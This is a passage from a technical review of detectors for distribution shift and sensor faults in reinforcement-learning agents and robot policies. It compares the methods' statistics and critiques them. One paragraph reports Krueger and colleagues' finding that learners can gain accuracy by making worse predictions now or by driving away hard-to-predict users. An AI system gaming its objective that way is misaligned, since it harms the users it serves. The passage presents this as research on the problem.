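A version called DEXTER+C adds a CUSUM alarm without slack, which keeps a running sum of how far each score exceeds the normal average. The alarm threshold is the value that this sum exceeds at some point in only 1% of a set of normal episodes.

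The false alarm rate will probably exceed the 1% target. In the published pseudocode, the sum resets to 0 whenever it would become negative during operation, but it can stay negative during calibration. A sum that resets is never lower than one that doesn't, so normal episodes will cross the threshold more often than planned. For long episodes, the false alarm rate is about 2%.

To test the detector, Nasvytis and colleagues trained policies with independent observation noise already present. At a random moment in each test episode, the noise became correlated over time:

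Yₜ = φYₜ₋₁ + εₜ

Here Yₜ is the error at step t, φ sets how much of the previous error persists, and εₜ is fresh random noise. In a harder "2-step" version, the error depends on the one two steps earlier. The three simulated tasks were Cartpole (balancing a pole), Acrobot (swinging up a two-part pendulum) and Reacher (moving an arm to a target). The three noise levels reduced a newly trained policy's return by about 1%, 25% and 50%.

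DEXTER had the highest AUROC in 17 of the 18 settings with observation noise. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a random anomalous case above a random normal one, so 0.5 is chance. PEDM, a detector that scores how badly a learned model predicts the next observation, averaged 0.59. Two statistical methods for detecting changes in many channels did better than PEDM on Cartpole and Acrobot but were close to chance on Reacher. On Cartpole and Acrobot, DEXTER+C raised an alarm after 8 to 43 steps on average. On Reacher with 2-step noise, it took 72 to 197 steps, where 200 meant no alarm.

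These results support the claim that one-step detectors can miss correlated noise, but the noise may have changed in strength as well as correlation. Nasvytis and colleagues say that its strength stays constant and only its correlation changes. According to their formula, however, the variance of the noise grows by a factor of 1/(1 − φ²) if ε stays the same. This factor is about 10 at φ = 0.95, the value they use as an illustration. Unless they reduced ε, the detectors may have been responding partly to stronger noise.

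The other reservation is that they report an AUROC below 0.5 as 1 minus its value, so 0.3 becomes 0.7. They justify this as a two-sided test, which makes some sense here because readings get smoother when independent noise becomes correlated at the same strength. In the earlier example, the variance of successive differences would fall from 0.52 to 0.045. But an alarm that sounds only at high scores would miss such a change, so a high reported AUROC doesn't guarantee a useful alarm.

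DEXTER's results were less convincing on older tests that changed the agent's actions or the physics. It generally beat PEDM on minor changes and lost to it on severe ones. On Cartpole, its AUROC for detecting random errors in the actions fell from 0.75 to 0.55 as the errors grew. Nasvytis and colleagues attribute its weakness on severe changes to the time it needs to fill a window, and they suggest combining both kinds of detector.

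### DEEDEE

Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, asked how many of the 794 features are necessary. Their detector keeps the isolation forests and the 10-step window but computes only two features for each channel. One is the mean of the window. The other is the similarity of the latest reading to the rest of the window:

similarity = s · exp(−D/σ²), with D = Σᵢ (x_last − xᵢ)²

The constants s and σ scale the result. The researchers set s to 1.5 and tuned σ on 100 episodes, a step that DEXTER doesn't need. If these episodes contained the anomalies that DEEDEE later had to find, the tuning gave it an advantage.

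The table gives the AUROC for correlated observation noise, averaged over the three noise levels.

| Task and noise | PEDM | DEXTER | DEEDEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole, 1-step | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Cartpole, 2-step | 0.56 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Reacher, 1-step | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Reacher, 2-step | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.78 |

Aljaafari and colleagues report that DEEDEE's average is about 5 points higher than DEXTER's. Nearly all of this gain comes from Reacher with 2-step noise, and the average gain in the other nine settings is less than 1 point. DEEDEE scores about 9 points higher than DEXTER when the correlated noise affects the state itself instead of the observation, but about 3 points lower on the older tests with changed actions or physics.

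The reduction in computation is much clearer. Training on 45 episodes of 100 steps took about 2 seconds, compared with 4 minutes for PEDM and 20 minutes for DEXTER. Aljaafari and colleagues put the speedup over DEXTER at about 600 times. Two features do roughly as well as DEXTER's 794, which suggests that most of the 794 add little, at least for these faults. An independent comparison by Mittag and colleagues supports this, since their small set of window features came within a point of DEXTER's average AUROC.

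Both features contribute. With correlated observation noise, the mean alone scored 0.78 on average, the similarity alone 0.82, and the two together 0.86. On the older Reacher tests, the similarity alone scored close to chance.

Aljaafari and colleagues leave open why features that don't measure time can detect noise that is correlated in time. Part of the answer may be that a window contains successive readings, so correlation between their errors affects its mean, even though their order doesn't. Independent errors mostly cancel in the mean of 10 readings. If successive errors have a correlation of 0.95, they cancel much less, and the variance of their mean is 8.5 times as large for the same strength of noise. With 2-step noise, it is 4.6 times as large. The similarity also changes because the latest error resembles the ones just before it, which reduces the noise part of D to less than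 a quarter of its value with independent errors.

### What observations alone cannot reveal

DEXTER and DEEDEE score each channel separately, so they can miss a fault that affects only the relationship between channels. For example, if a software error replaced the speed readings with those from another normal episode, each channel would still behave normally over time, but the speed would no longer match the change in position. The Mahalanobis distance may detect this if speed and position are normally correlated. Nasvytis and colleagues list features that span several channels as future work.

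Some faults leave the frequency of every observation unchanged. In the earlier two-door example, half the readings were "left" however unreliable the sensor became. Comparing readings can help if the agent gets several for the same prize. Two readings agree 98% of the time when the sensor is right 99% of the time, but only 58% of the time when it is right 70% of the time. If the agent gets only one reading per prize, it cannot detect the fault from the observations alone.

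Detectors based on the frequency of readings cannot detect a delay, as Mittag and colleagues point out, because each late reading still looks normal. Features over a window help little, because the delayed readings still arrive in their normal order, except when the delay begins and the readings jump back in time. For the signal with correlation 0.99, a delay of 5 steps causes a single jump about twice the size of a normal difference between consecutive readings, which is easy to overlook.

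A delay can also be detected through its effect on the agent's behaviour. With a delay of 5 steps, the earlier cart would swing widely under the threshold policy, and its readings would clearly show this. The cautious policy with k = 0.1 still brought the cart to rest on the line, so the readings would not reveal the delay. Mittag and colleagues added the delay to episodes that had already been recorded, so the policy could not react to it. Their test may therefore underestimate how well observations reveal a delay when the policy reacts strongly.

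Feedback can also hide a sensor fault. Suppose the position sensor of the cautious cart develops a bias that grows by 0.001 per step. The policy keeps steering the reading back towards 0, so the reading settles at 0.001/0.1 = 0.01. After 500 steps the bias is 0.5 and the cart is 0.49 from the line, but the reading has never been more than 0.01 from its normal value of 0.

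## Detecting a shift from failed predictions and from the policy network

A detector that also records the agent's actions can find the slowly growing bias in the cart's sensor. Over the 500 steps, the policy's commands added up to a movement of −0.49, but the reading rose by 0.01. The difference of 0.5 is the bias. If random pushes with a standard deviation of 0.01 also moved the cart at each step, they would add an error of about 0.22 to this sum and make the bias harder to see.

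Some detectors use a transition model, which learns to predict the next observation from the current observation and action, and compare its predictions with the actual observations. Others check the policy network or the agent's estimates of future reward for signs of an unfamiliar input.

### The probabilistic ensemble detector

Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, developed PEDM, the detector that did poorly on correlated noise in the tests by Nasvytis and colleagues. It works as follows:

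1. Run the trained policy under normal conditions and record every observation, action and next observation. The researchers recorded 50 episodes and set 5 aside.
2. Train five neural networks on the other 45. Each network predicts a mean μ and a variance σ² for every channel of the next observation. The networks start from different random weights, and each learns from its own random sample of the transitions.
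3. At each step in operation, draw 200 possible next observations from each network's prediction, or 1,000 in total. When the real observation arrives, compute its mean squared distance from every draw. The smallest distance is the anomaly score.
4. Raise an alarm if the score passes a threshold, such as the highest score in the 5 episodes set aside.

For each channel, training minimises

½ log σ² + (o′ − μ)²/(2σ²).

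If a network predicts too small a variance, its errors increase the loss sharply, and if it predicts too large a variance, the first term increases the loss. The networks therefore learn how random each outcome normally is.

The smallest distance works because one good prediction is enough to classify an observation as normal. Suppose all five networks predict a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 for a single channel. Among 1,000 draws, the nearest to a reading of 2 is typically about 0.01 away. A reading of 5 is about 1.8 from the nearest draw, because the highest draw is usually around 3.2. Haider and colleagues found that the minimum did better than the mean, median or maximum in all their scenarios. They note that with enough draws the minimum would in theory approach 0 even for anomalies.

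The researchers first changed the physics and the actions of four simulated robots. Severe changes, of up to 100% of the original value, gave an AUROC between 0.85 and 0.96. Changes of 1% gave 0.47 to 0.58, which is close to chance, but they changed the policy's return by no more than 1%. On Cartpole, the policy corrected even strong disturbances so well that the states stayed similar to those in training. A nearest-neighbour detector that used only states scored 0.49, while PEDM scored 0.96 because the actions no longer had their usual results.

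They then tested the sensor faults from the 2021 benchmark by Danesh and Fern on seven tasks:

| Fault | AUROC over the seven tasks | AUROC on CartPole | CartPole return (500 without a fault) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.99 to 1.00 | 1.00 | 311 |
| Sensor shutdown | 0.87 to 1.00 | 0.89 | 296 |
| Calibration failure | 0.89 to 1.00 | 0.96 | 381 |
| Sensor drift | 0.57 to 1.00 | 0.57 | 468 |

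Haider and colleagues point out that drift, the fault PEDM detected least well, also reduced the return the least. This only partly excuses the weak detection, because drift still reduced the return by 6% on CartPole and by 13% on LunarLander, where the AUROC was 0.74. On Acrobot, PEDM detected drift perfectly, although drift did not reduce the return there.

Danesh and Fern's detector, RIQN, uses all earlier states to predict several steps ahead. PEDM's average beat RIQN's published figures on three of the seven tasks and was worse on four. Haider and colleagues could not reproduce those figures, so the comparison is weak evidence about which detector is better.

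An AUROC also doesn't determine where to set the alarm threshold. With the threshold at the highest score on normal data, PEDM's F1 score was 0.92 on Cartpole but only 0.60 on HalfCheetah. F1 combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of anomalous steps detected. The HalfCheetah result is worse than that of a detector that raises an alarm at every step, which would score about 0.67 because about half of all steps in these tests were anomalous.

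The researchers attribute this to the amount of data. HalfCheetah's 5 reserved episodes contain 5,000 steps, compared with 750 to 1,000 for the other robots, and the highest of 5,000 scores tends to be higher than the highest of 1,000. Using the average normal score instead of the highest raised the F1 score on HalfCheetah to 0.83 but lowered it on Cartpole to 0.62. A fixed percentile of the normal scores would depend less on how many episodes the engineer reserves.

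### Why noise in either reading raises the error

Suppose the state follows s′ = As + a + w, where A sets how much of the present state carries over and w is an unpredictable push with variance v. A model trained on exact readings predicts Ao + a. If the current reading then contains an error e and the next one an error e′, the prediction misses by

o′ − (Ao + a) = w + e′ − Ae.

The error e′ changes the outcome that the detector observes, and e makes the model predict from the wrong starting state. A single bad reading therefore raises the score at two successive steps, first as the observed outcome and then as the starting state for the next prediction. The action adds no error, even if the policy chose it because of the wrong reading, since the detector uses the command the agent actually gave.

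If the observation errors are independent with variance σ², the prediction error has variance v + (1 + A²)σ². Knowing the actions can make this small increase easy to detect. Suppose a cart with A = 1 and v = 0.01 follows a planned route whose steps have variance 1. Sensor noise of variance 0.25 raises the variance of successive differences from 1.01 to 1.51, but it raises the variance of the prediction error 51-fold, from 0.01 to 0.51.

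The model can also reveal a delay. If each reading is k steps old, the change between two readings comes from the action k steps ago, while the model expects the effect of the present action. The miss is then

w + aₜ₋ₖ − aₜ.

If the steps of the planned route are independent, its variance is 2.01 instead of 0.01. The delay can't be detected when the actions hardly change, as with the cautious cart at rest on its line.

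A constant bias b causes a prediction error of b when it begins and (1 − A)b afterwards. With A = 1, the prediction error disappears after the first step because both readings contain the same bias. With A = 2, as in the earlier cart whose displacement doubles unless the agent acts, a prediction error of size b persists. Relations between channels also help reveal a bias. If a speed sensor reads 0.5 metres per second too high, a model that predicts position from speed is wrong at every step. Slow drift adds only a little new error per step, which may be another reason for PEDM's low scores on it.

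If successive errors have correlation ρ, the variance of the miss becomes v + (1 + A² − 2Aρ)σ². With A = 1 and ρ = 0.95, the part due to noise falls from 2σ² to 0.1σ². This helps to explain why PEDM did poorly on correlated noise. The normal data in those tests already contained independent noise, so correlated noise of the same strength made the readings easier to predict.

In the "2-step" version, neighbouring errors are uncorrelated, so the prediction error should hardly change. This fits the Reacher results of Aljaafari and colleagues, where PEDM scored at chance with 2-step noise but far from chance with 1-step noise. Cartpole fits less well, because PEDM scored about the same with both. The chance-level score on Reacher also helps answer the earlier question of whether the noise had become stronger. A large increase should have raised PEDM's score, so the noise there probably grew little,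 if at all.

### Disagreement between the models

A second signal is how much the predictions of an ensemble's members differ. A monitor can compute this disagreement before the action takes effect, because the calculation needs only the current observation and action. The disagreement is meant to measure epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty due to a lack of data. Networks that start from different weights should agree where they had plenty of training examples and may differ elsewhere.

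Disagreement between networks cannot reveal a changed outcome if the input looks normal. Suppose five networks predict that a joint will move to 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.1. If the limb has become heavier and the joint moves only to 1.0, the prediction error is large, but the variance of the five predictions is still 0.004.

Haider and colleagues compared the two signals with the same networks, using the variance of all 1,000 draws as the second:

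| Robot | AUROC, smallest prediction error | AUROC, variance of the draws |
|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 0.96 | 0.49 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.93 | 0.70 |
| Pusher | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Reacher | 0.89 | 0.48 |

The researchers suspect that the ensemble members often make similar predictions on anomalous states, and that these predictions are wrong and far too confident. This is plausible, since the five networks share an architecture and most of their data. But the comparison also put disagreement at a disadvantage, because the researchers changed the dynamics. On Cartpole the states stayed familiar, so the networks' predictions were unlikely to differ much.

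The variance of the draws also measures more than disagreement between the networks. It equals the average variance that the networks predict plus the variance between their means, so a normally unpredictable moment, such as a foot hitting the ground, can have a high variance even if all five networks agree. These results show that the variance is a poor substitute for prediction error when the physics changes, but they are weaker evidence about unfamiliar sensor readings.

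### A guaranteed detection rate

Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025) claim in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* that their detector finds anomalies at a rate the engineer chooses in advance. It uses five conditional variational autoencoders. Each one compresses the next state into a short random code, then reconstructs that state from the code and the current state. The models do not receive the action, so what they learn depends on the policy that produced the training data.

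The reconstruction error should be high for a transition that was rare in training, either because the state is unfamiliar or because the environment has changed. To set the threshold, the engineer records the errors of all five models over many normal steps and finds the value below which a chosen share δ of them fall. The detector raises an alarm if all five errors are at or above this threshold. Prashant and colleagues state that this guarantees a true-positive rate of 1 − δ.

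The guaranteed detection rate comes with a very high false-alarm rate. With δ = 0.05, the threshold is at the 5th percentile of the normal errors, so any one model's error on a normal transition exceeds it 95% of the time. If the five errors were independent, all five would exceed it 77% of the time. But when one model reconstructs a transition badly, the others probably do too, so the rate would be higher. The paper acknowledges that a high guaranteed detection rate brings many false positives, and it uses the ensemble partly to reduce them. To get a false-alarm rate of 5% from a single model, an engineer would have to set δ to 0.95, which would lower the guaranteed detection rate to 5%.

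Even this guarantee holds only if abnormal errors are at least as likely as normal ones to exceed any given value. The threshold comes from conformal prediction, which ranks a new score among scores from calibration data. Here those data are all normal, so the ranking establishes only how often normal errors pass the threshold. With the added assumption, a single model detects at least 95% of anomalies at δ = 0.05. If all five models' errors must pass the threshold, the guaranteed minimum is 75%, because each model could miss a different 5% of cases.

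Correlated noise, or a sensor that freezes while the agent is in a common resting position, can break the assumption by making readings easier to predict than normal. The calibration data must also represent normal operation. The ranking relies on successive errors being exchangeable, and errors from one episode generally are not.

Prashant and colleagues tested the detector on four simulated tasks with 2,000 episodes each. Half the episodes were normal, a quarter had random errors in the actions, and a quarter had changed physics. The AUROC for the changed environments was 0.73 to 0.81, compared with 0.65 to 0.80 for PEDM and 0.66 to 0.71 for DEXTER. These results support using the model to score transitions, but they don't test the guarantee, because AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds. None of the experiments disturbed the agent's observations.

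### Distances between activations

A transition model requires extra training, but the policy network already contains some information about which inputs are normal. Its last hidden layer produces activations, the numbers from which the final layer computes the action probabilities. *A Simple Unified Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) applies the Mahalanobis distance to these activations, while Mittag and colleagues apply it to features of the recorded trajectory.

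The framework sorts normal observations by the action the policy chooses. For each action, it fits a Gaussian distribution with a mean and a covariance matrix to the activations. A new observation is suspicious if its activations are far from all of these distributions, so its score is their distance from the nearest one.

A few outliers in the reference data can distort the estimated mean and covariance. Suppose 95% of the values of one activation have mean 0 and variance 1, and the other 5% have mean 10 and the same variance. The ordinary estimates are a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 5.75. An activation of 4 then has a squared distance of only 2.1, although it is four standard deviations from the mean of the main group. The framework therefore includes a robust version that limits the influence of outliers on both estimates, for example by computing them from the most tightly packed part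 of the data. The squared distance at 4 would then be close to 16.

If the activations are normally distributed, their squared distance follows a chi-squared distribution, so the threshold can be set without any anomalous data. With 50 activations, the average squared distance is 50, and 5% of non-anomalous observations exceed 67.5. Taking the nearest of several actions can only lower the score, so the false-alarm rate at that threshold would be 5% or less. But many networks set every negative activation to zero, which makes the activations non-normal, and the true false-alarm rate may differ a lot from the nominal one.

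The main experiments used a frozen policy on six Atari games and three kinds of abnormal observation: images with random noise, images with adversarial changes, and images from outside the game. The 2021 paper reports that the distances detected these outliers effectively. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *A Distance-Based Anomaly Detection Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, report the same for classical control tasks and autonomous driving scenarios. They also used the framework while policies were still training.

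An image from outside the game tests the distance on an extreme change that a sensor fault would rarely produce. An adversarial change to an observation can be tiny, but it has to alter the activations of the last hidden layer to alter the action probabilities, so those activations are a sensible place to look for it. The distance can still miss an attack that moves the activations from one action's normal range to another's.

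An advantage of using activations is that they and the score stay the same when noise affects only a channel that the policy has learned to ignore, since such noise doesn't change the agent's behaviour either. But the distance is calculated separately for each observation, so it doesn't detect a delayed reading, which is normal in itself and produces normal activations. A small constant bias may also leave the activations in their usual range.

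### Entropy, value estimates and predicted returns

A simpler signal is the policy's own indecision. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the actions:

H(o) = −Σₐ π(a|o) log π(a|o)

With two actions, the policy's entropy is 0.69 when both are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. Entropy should rise in unfamiliar situations, where the policy is expected to be less certain which action to take. Haider and colleagues note that an early entropy detector had been tried only on a grid world with a changed layout and a lunar lander with a moved landing pad, so it had not been tested on sensor faults.

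A policy's entropy can be low on observations that never occurred in training and high on familiar ones. For example, if the cart steers left with probability 1/(1 + e⁻⁴ᵒ) at reading o, and its readings in training lay between −1 and 1, the entropy is 0.69 on the line, where o is 0 and either action is fine. It falls to 0.37 at a reading of 0.5 and to almost 0 at a reading of 5, which never occurred in training. A detector that flags high entropy would therefore raise alarms on the line and miss the reading of 5. If a policy draws its action from a normal distribution with a fixed standard deviation, its entropy is the same for every observation and cannot reveal a shift.

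A policy network can be confident on unfamiliar inputs because training constrains its outputs only where it had data. Many networks are piecewise linear, so their outputs continue in a straight line far enough from the training data. The score of one action then keeps rising relative to the others, and its probability approaches 100% when the scores are converted into probabilities. The network's confidence therefore reflects how far an input is from the boundary between actions rather than how familiar it is. An ensemble may agree on a wrong action because its networks can extrapolate in similar ways.

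Other detectors try to measure the missing knowledge directly. Monte Carlo dropout runs the same network many times with randomly chosen units switched off, and DropConnect does so with individual connections. The variation in the outputs serves as the score. Prashant and colleagues tested two earlier detectors of this kind, UBOOD and MC-DC:

| Detector | AUROC, rarely visited states | AUROC, changed physics |
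|---|---|---|
| UBOOD (dropout) | 0.76 to 0.88 | 0.38 to 0.67 |
| MC-DC (DropConnect) | 0.60 to 0.69 | 0.55 to 0.75 |

UBOOD detected unfamiliar states fairly well but did worse than chance on Ant with changed physics. This is consistent with the limitation of disagreement between transition models, because a score that depends only on the input does not change when a familiar state starts leading to a different next state.

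Disagreement between value networks has the same limitation. An agent can train several networks to estimate the return Q(o,a) and use the variance of their estimates as a score. If the variance is high but the transition is normal, Prashant and colleagues infer that an uncertain state lies ahead, because uncertainty about future rewards carries back into earlier estimates. The variance could then serve as an early warning, though they count the present transition as normal. If the variance is low but the transition is improbable, they suggest that the environment may have changed in a way the value networks cannot detect, or that the outcome may be highly random.

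In SAC, two value networks also learn from the same target, so they may agree only because an error in that target affects both. A sensor fault that produces readings unlike those in training might still make them disagree, but the evidence from changed physics gives little reason to rely on that disagreement to detect the fault.

Some agents predict the whole distribution of possible returns instead of just the average. *Detecting Environment Changes via Quantile Spread in Quantile Regression Deep-Q Networks* (Stan, 2025), a bachelor's thesis, tests whether the spread of this distribution can signal a change in the environment. The agent learned to balance a pole of length 0.5 and predicted ten quantiles of the return for each action. Stan measured the spread as the difference between the 75th and 25th percentiles for the chosen action and averaged it over the second half of each episode,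 running 100 episodes per pole length.

| Pole length | Mean spread of predicted returns |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.60 |
| 0.45 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 (training) | 0.19 |
| 0.55 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 2.18 |
| 2 | 2.64 |
| 3 | 2.19 |
| 10 | 1.45 |
| 20 | 1.03 |

Changing the pole's length by 10% had no visible effect on the spread, though the agent also kept the pole up for the full 500 steps. At a length of 0.1, the agent still completed every episode, but the spread tripled. Above a length of 2, the spread fell as the change grew, so it is a poor measure of how severe the change is. Stan concludes that the spread reliably increases with changes in the dynamics, but the last three rows contradict this.

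There is no strong reason for the spread to grow steadily. It represents how much returns vary for a given observation, and an agent can predict a narrow range for an unfamiliar state and still be quite wrong. The experiment was deterministic and changed only the pole. In a noisy environment, returns vary even in normal operation, which Stan expects to make a shift harder to recognise.

### Monitors for robot policies

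Researchers now apply several of these signals to vision-language-action models (VLAs), large networks that control robots from camera images and written instructions. Developers typically train VLAs on recorded demonstrations. Once deployed, a VLA faces the same problem as any frozen policy. In *VLA-FAIL*, Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026) point out that transition models are less suitable here because predicting camera images takes a lot of computation and the predictions are noisy. Their monitor combines two signals that take less computation.

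The first is the Mahalanobis distance of the last layer's activations from those on the training data. These VLAs turn random noise into an action in several steps, so the activations vary even if the observation stays the same. The monitor removes this variation by always using the same noise sample. The policy plans a sequence of actions at once. The monitor computes a distance for each position in the sequence and keeps the largest.

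The second signal compares successive plans. The robot carries out only the first part of each plan before making a new one, so successive plans overlap in time. The monitor measures how much the overlapping parts differ, relative to the robot's speed. Because a robot may have good reason to change its plan once, each new comparison contributes only 10% to a running average. After a lasting jump in disagreement, the average moves about 65% of the way to its new level in ten comparisons. The activation distance needs no such smoothing and can raise an alarm earlier.

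An alarm sounds if either signal passes its threshold, which is set using calibration data without failures. The tests covered two VLAs, X-VLA and π0.5, on six real manipulation tasks, with about 80 runs per policy. The table covers three of the tasks and includes the entropy of the policy's actions, estimated from 32 samples per step. The scores are areas under the precision–recall curve. A score of 1 means some threshold catches every failure without a false alarm.

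| Task and policy | Action entropy | Plan consistency | Activation distance | Consistency or distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks, X-VLA | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Blocks, π0.5 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Drawer, X-VLA | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Drawer, π0.5 | 0.31 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Cups, X-VLA | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| Cups, π0.5 | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

Entropy worked reasonably well for X-VLA but much less well for π0.5. The two new signals complement each other, since consistency did better on Blocks and distance did better on Drawer. Combining them gave steadier results but not always the best ones, because a rule that raises an alarm when either signal does also produces the false alarms of both.

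An earlier study, *SAFE* (2025), had similar results. Distances between internal features detected failures well, but uncertainty in the model's output tokens did not. Comparing several sampled actions also worked better than token uncertainty, but drawing ten samples instead of one made two VLAs 1.5 and 2.2 times slower. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) gets a form of ensemble disagreement from a single model by slightly changing its parameters and measuring how much its actions differ.

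These monitors are designed to predict task failure rather than detect a shift. Seligmann and colleagues note that an unfamiliar state need not lead to failure and that some failures occur without any visible anomaly. A good score in the table therefore does not show that a monitor would detect a noisy camera. Plan consistency could miss a constant bias, since successive plans would all contain the same error and might still agree with one another.

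*RoboMonitor* (Ajith, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) uses prediction only in training. The network first learns from 25 hours of robot recordings to predict features of future camera images, given the robot's commands. The researchers then discard the predictor and train the rest of the network on episodes in which people have labelled the task's phases, failures and completion. In operation, the monitor receives only camera images and the instruction, so it works without access to the policy.

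With 52 labelled episodes, it identified the phase of the task correctly 93% of the time. Failures were harder to identify. Its average precision for them, another summary of precision and recall, was 46%, compared with 59% for Robometer, a general model of robot progress, after training on the same labels. With 100 episodes, it reached 72%. A much smaller monitor may be enough for some purposes. *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026) reports that a lightweight estimate of task progress separated successes from failures about as well as a fine-tuned Robometer with 4 billion parameters.

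A monitor that is independent of the policy helps only if its own inputs are reliable. If faulty joint sensors cause a robot to drop an object, a separate camera could show the drop. But if the monitor relies on the same faulty camera as the policy, it also receives bad images and needs its own check for covariate shift.

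## Telling a sensor change from a change in the world or in the policy

An alarm shows that recent data differ from the detector's reference data, but not why. The sensor may have failed, the world may have changed, or the agent may have learned to behave differently. An engineer should repair the sensor in the first case and retrain the agent in the second, but should not intervene in the third if the agent is learning normally.

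Different causes can produce exactly the same data. When the position sensor of the cautious cart drifts by 0.001 per step, each reading equals the previous one plus the agent's command plus the drift:

o′ = o + a + 0.001

Suppose instead that the sensor is exact, but a steady wind pushes the cart by 0.001 per step. Whatever the agent does, the readings follow the same equation as they did with the bad sensor, so a transition model makes the same errors in both cases. But the cart in the wind settles 0.01 from the line, while the cart with the bad sensor keeps moving away from it.

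Wibowo and colleagues estimate when an unknown shift occurred by comparing average performance before and after each possible time. They caution that a drop in performance found this way does not identify which component changed, or even prove that there was a shift.

### How learning changes the observations

Any policy update can change the agent's actions and therefore the states it visits. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) call a change in an algorithm's inputs "auto-induced distributional shift" when the algorithm itself causes it. For example, a crash-prediction system causes such a shift if its warnings help drivers avoid crashes, because this changes the data it later receives. If the system was trained in summer and then encounters snowy roads, the shift is not auto-induced, because the snow would have fallen anyway.

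Reinforcement learning normally encourages shifts caused by changes in the policy, since an agent earns more reward by reaching better states, but these shifts can still set off a detector. If a robot learns to run after a long period of walking, a detector fitted on the walking data may raise an alarm at almost every step, although the sensors and the physics have not changed.

Learning can also hide a sensor fault. Suppose the cart receives a random push of variance 1 at every step and its sensor is exact. With k = 0.1, the readings have variance 5.3, and alarm limits are set at ±4.5 so that 5% of readings fall outside them. The policy then improves to k = 1, which reduces the variance to 1. If the sensor now develops noise of variance 1, the variance of the readings triples, but fewer than 1% of them fall outside the limits.

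Some auto-induced shifts are unwanted. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a recommendation system that can become more accurate either by predicting clicks better or by driving away users who are hard to predict. They built small tests in which a learner could reduce its future errors by making a worse prediction now. Learners given ordinary gradient training did not do this. Adding population-based training, which repeatedly replaces the worst of several learners with copies of the best, could lead them to do it, even though performance was measured in the same way. Changing only the training procedure may therefore change which inputs a system later receives.

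### Checks that policy updates leave unchanged

An engineer can rule out learning as the cause of a change by monitoring a quantity that does not depend on the current policy. The table shows how four quantities respond to each possible cause.

| Quantity | Policy update | Sensor fault | Change in the physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency of each observation | Changes | Usually changes | Usually changes |
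| Next observation, given the current one and the action | Same, if an observation identifies the state | Usually changes | Usually changes |
| Observations under a frozen reference policy | Same | Usually changes | Usually changes |
| Difference between two sensors | Same, if their errors do not depend on the state | Changes, unless both fail alike | Same, under the same condition |

The second row is the basis of the transition models in the previous section. One can write the probability of the next observation as

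p(o′|o,a) = Σₛ p(s|o) Σₛ′ p(s′|s,a) p(o′|s′).

The last two factors describe the physics and the sensor. By Bayes' rule, the first factor, p(s|o), depends on how often the policy visits each state. If an observation identifies the state, p(s|o) is 1 for that state and the formula no longer depends on the policy.

When the sensor is noisy, a change in policy can change the average next reading, even for the same current reading and action. If the cart's sensor has noise of variance 1, on average 84% of a reading is real displacement under k = 0.1, but only 67% under k = 1. After a reading of 3, a model fitted to the early policy (k = 0.1) therefore predicts that the next reading will be 2.5 plus the action, while the average under k = 1 is 2 plus the action. A model that uses several past readings would usually have a smaller error.

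The model also needs training data for the actions that the new policy takes. A network trained only on walking may make poor predictions about running even if the physics is the same.

Comparing two sensors that measure the same quantity avoids the need for a model. Their difference is

o₁ − o₂ = (s + e₁) − (s + e₂) = e₁ − e₂,

so the state cancels. If the cart has two position sensors and one drifts, they differ by 0.5 after 500 steps. If the wind is pushing the cart, they agree. A disagreement does not reveal which of the two is wrong, but a third sensor can settle this by majority if only one has failed.

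Errors that the sensors share also cancel when their readings are compared. Two identical cameras in the same fog may give the same wrong reading, so it helps to combine instruments that work in different ways, such as a camera and a wheel counter.

### Refitting the detector during training

Another approach is to refit the detector regularly on a moving window of recent data, so that it adapts as the policy changes. This works if learning is slow and faults appear quickly compared with the length of the window. The detector can miss a slow fault because the fault becomes part of the reference data. Suppose a sensor measures a constant temperature but drifts by 0.001 degrees per step, and the detector compares each reading with the average of the last 200. The difference never exceeds about 0.1 degrees, even though the sensor's error reaches 5 degrees after 5,000 steps.

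*A Simple Unified Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* uses a moving window while PPO trains on Atari games. As with a frozen policy, it scores an observation by how far the network's activations lie from their normal range. The training procedure is as follows:

1. Train the policy on clean observations for the first half of training, and fit the detector on them.
2. In the second half, collect stretches of play and score their observations. Treat a whole stretch as abnormal if half its observations pass the threshold.
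3. Discard the abnormal stretches and update the policy on the rest.
4. Refit the detector for each action after 5,120 new examples, using the latest 10,240.

Refitting a detector on data it has accepted can perpetuate its mistakes. The framework therefore fits a second detector on the rejected observations. When the two detectors agree, the framework uses their shared result, and when they conflict, it picks one of the two results at random. In tests on Breakout, the second detector clearly improved accuracy with the ordinary Mahalanobis distance but made little difference with the robust version.

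In the main training experiments, the researchers ran eight copies of each game in parallel for a total of 10 million steps. In four copies, they corrupted every observation with random noise or adversarial changes, or replaced it with an image from another game. They compared the detectors with an ideal one, which removed exactly the corrupted data, and with one that guessed at random. Each result is an average of three runs.

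Removing the data that the detector flagged reduced the harm to the return. However, the return did not depend strongly on the detector's accuracy, and according to the paper, even high accuracy may improve the return only slightly. The set-up probably explains part of this. Half the copies were always clean, so PPO had good data to learn from even with a poor detector. PPO had also trained for about five million steps before any corruption began. A perfect detector would also leave it with only half as much data.

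The robust distance had done better with frozen policies, but it was not consistently better during training. Compressing the activations from 512 numbers to 50 made the robust calculation practical but, according to the paper, may have removed useful information.

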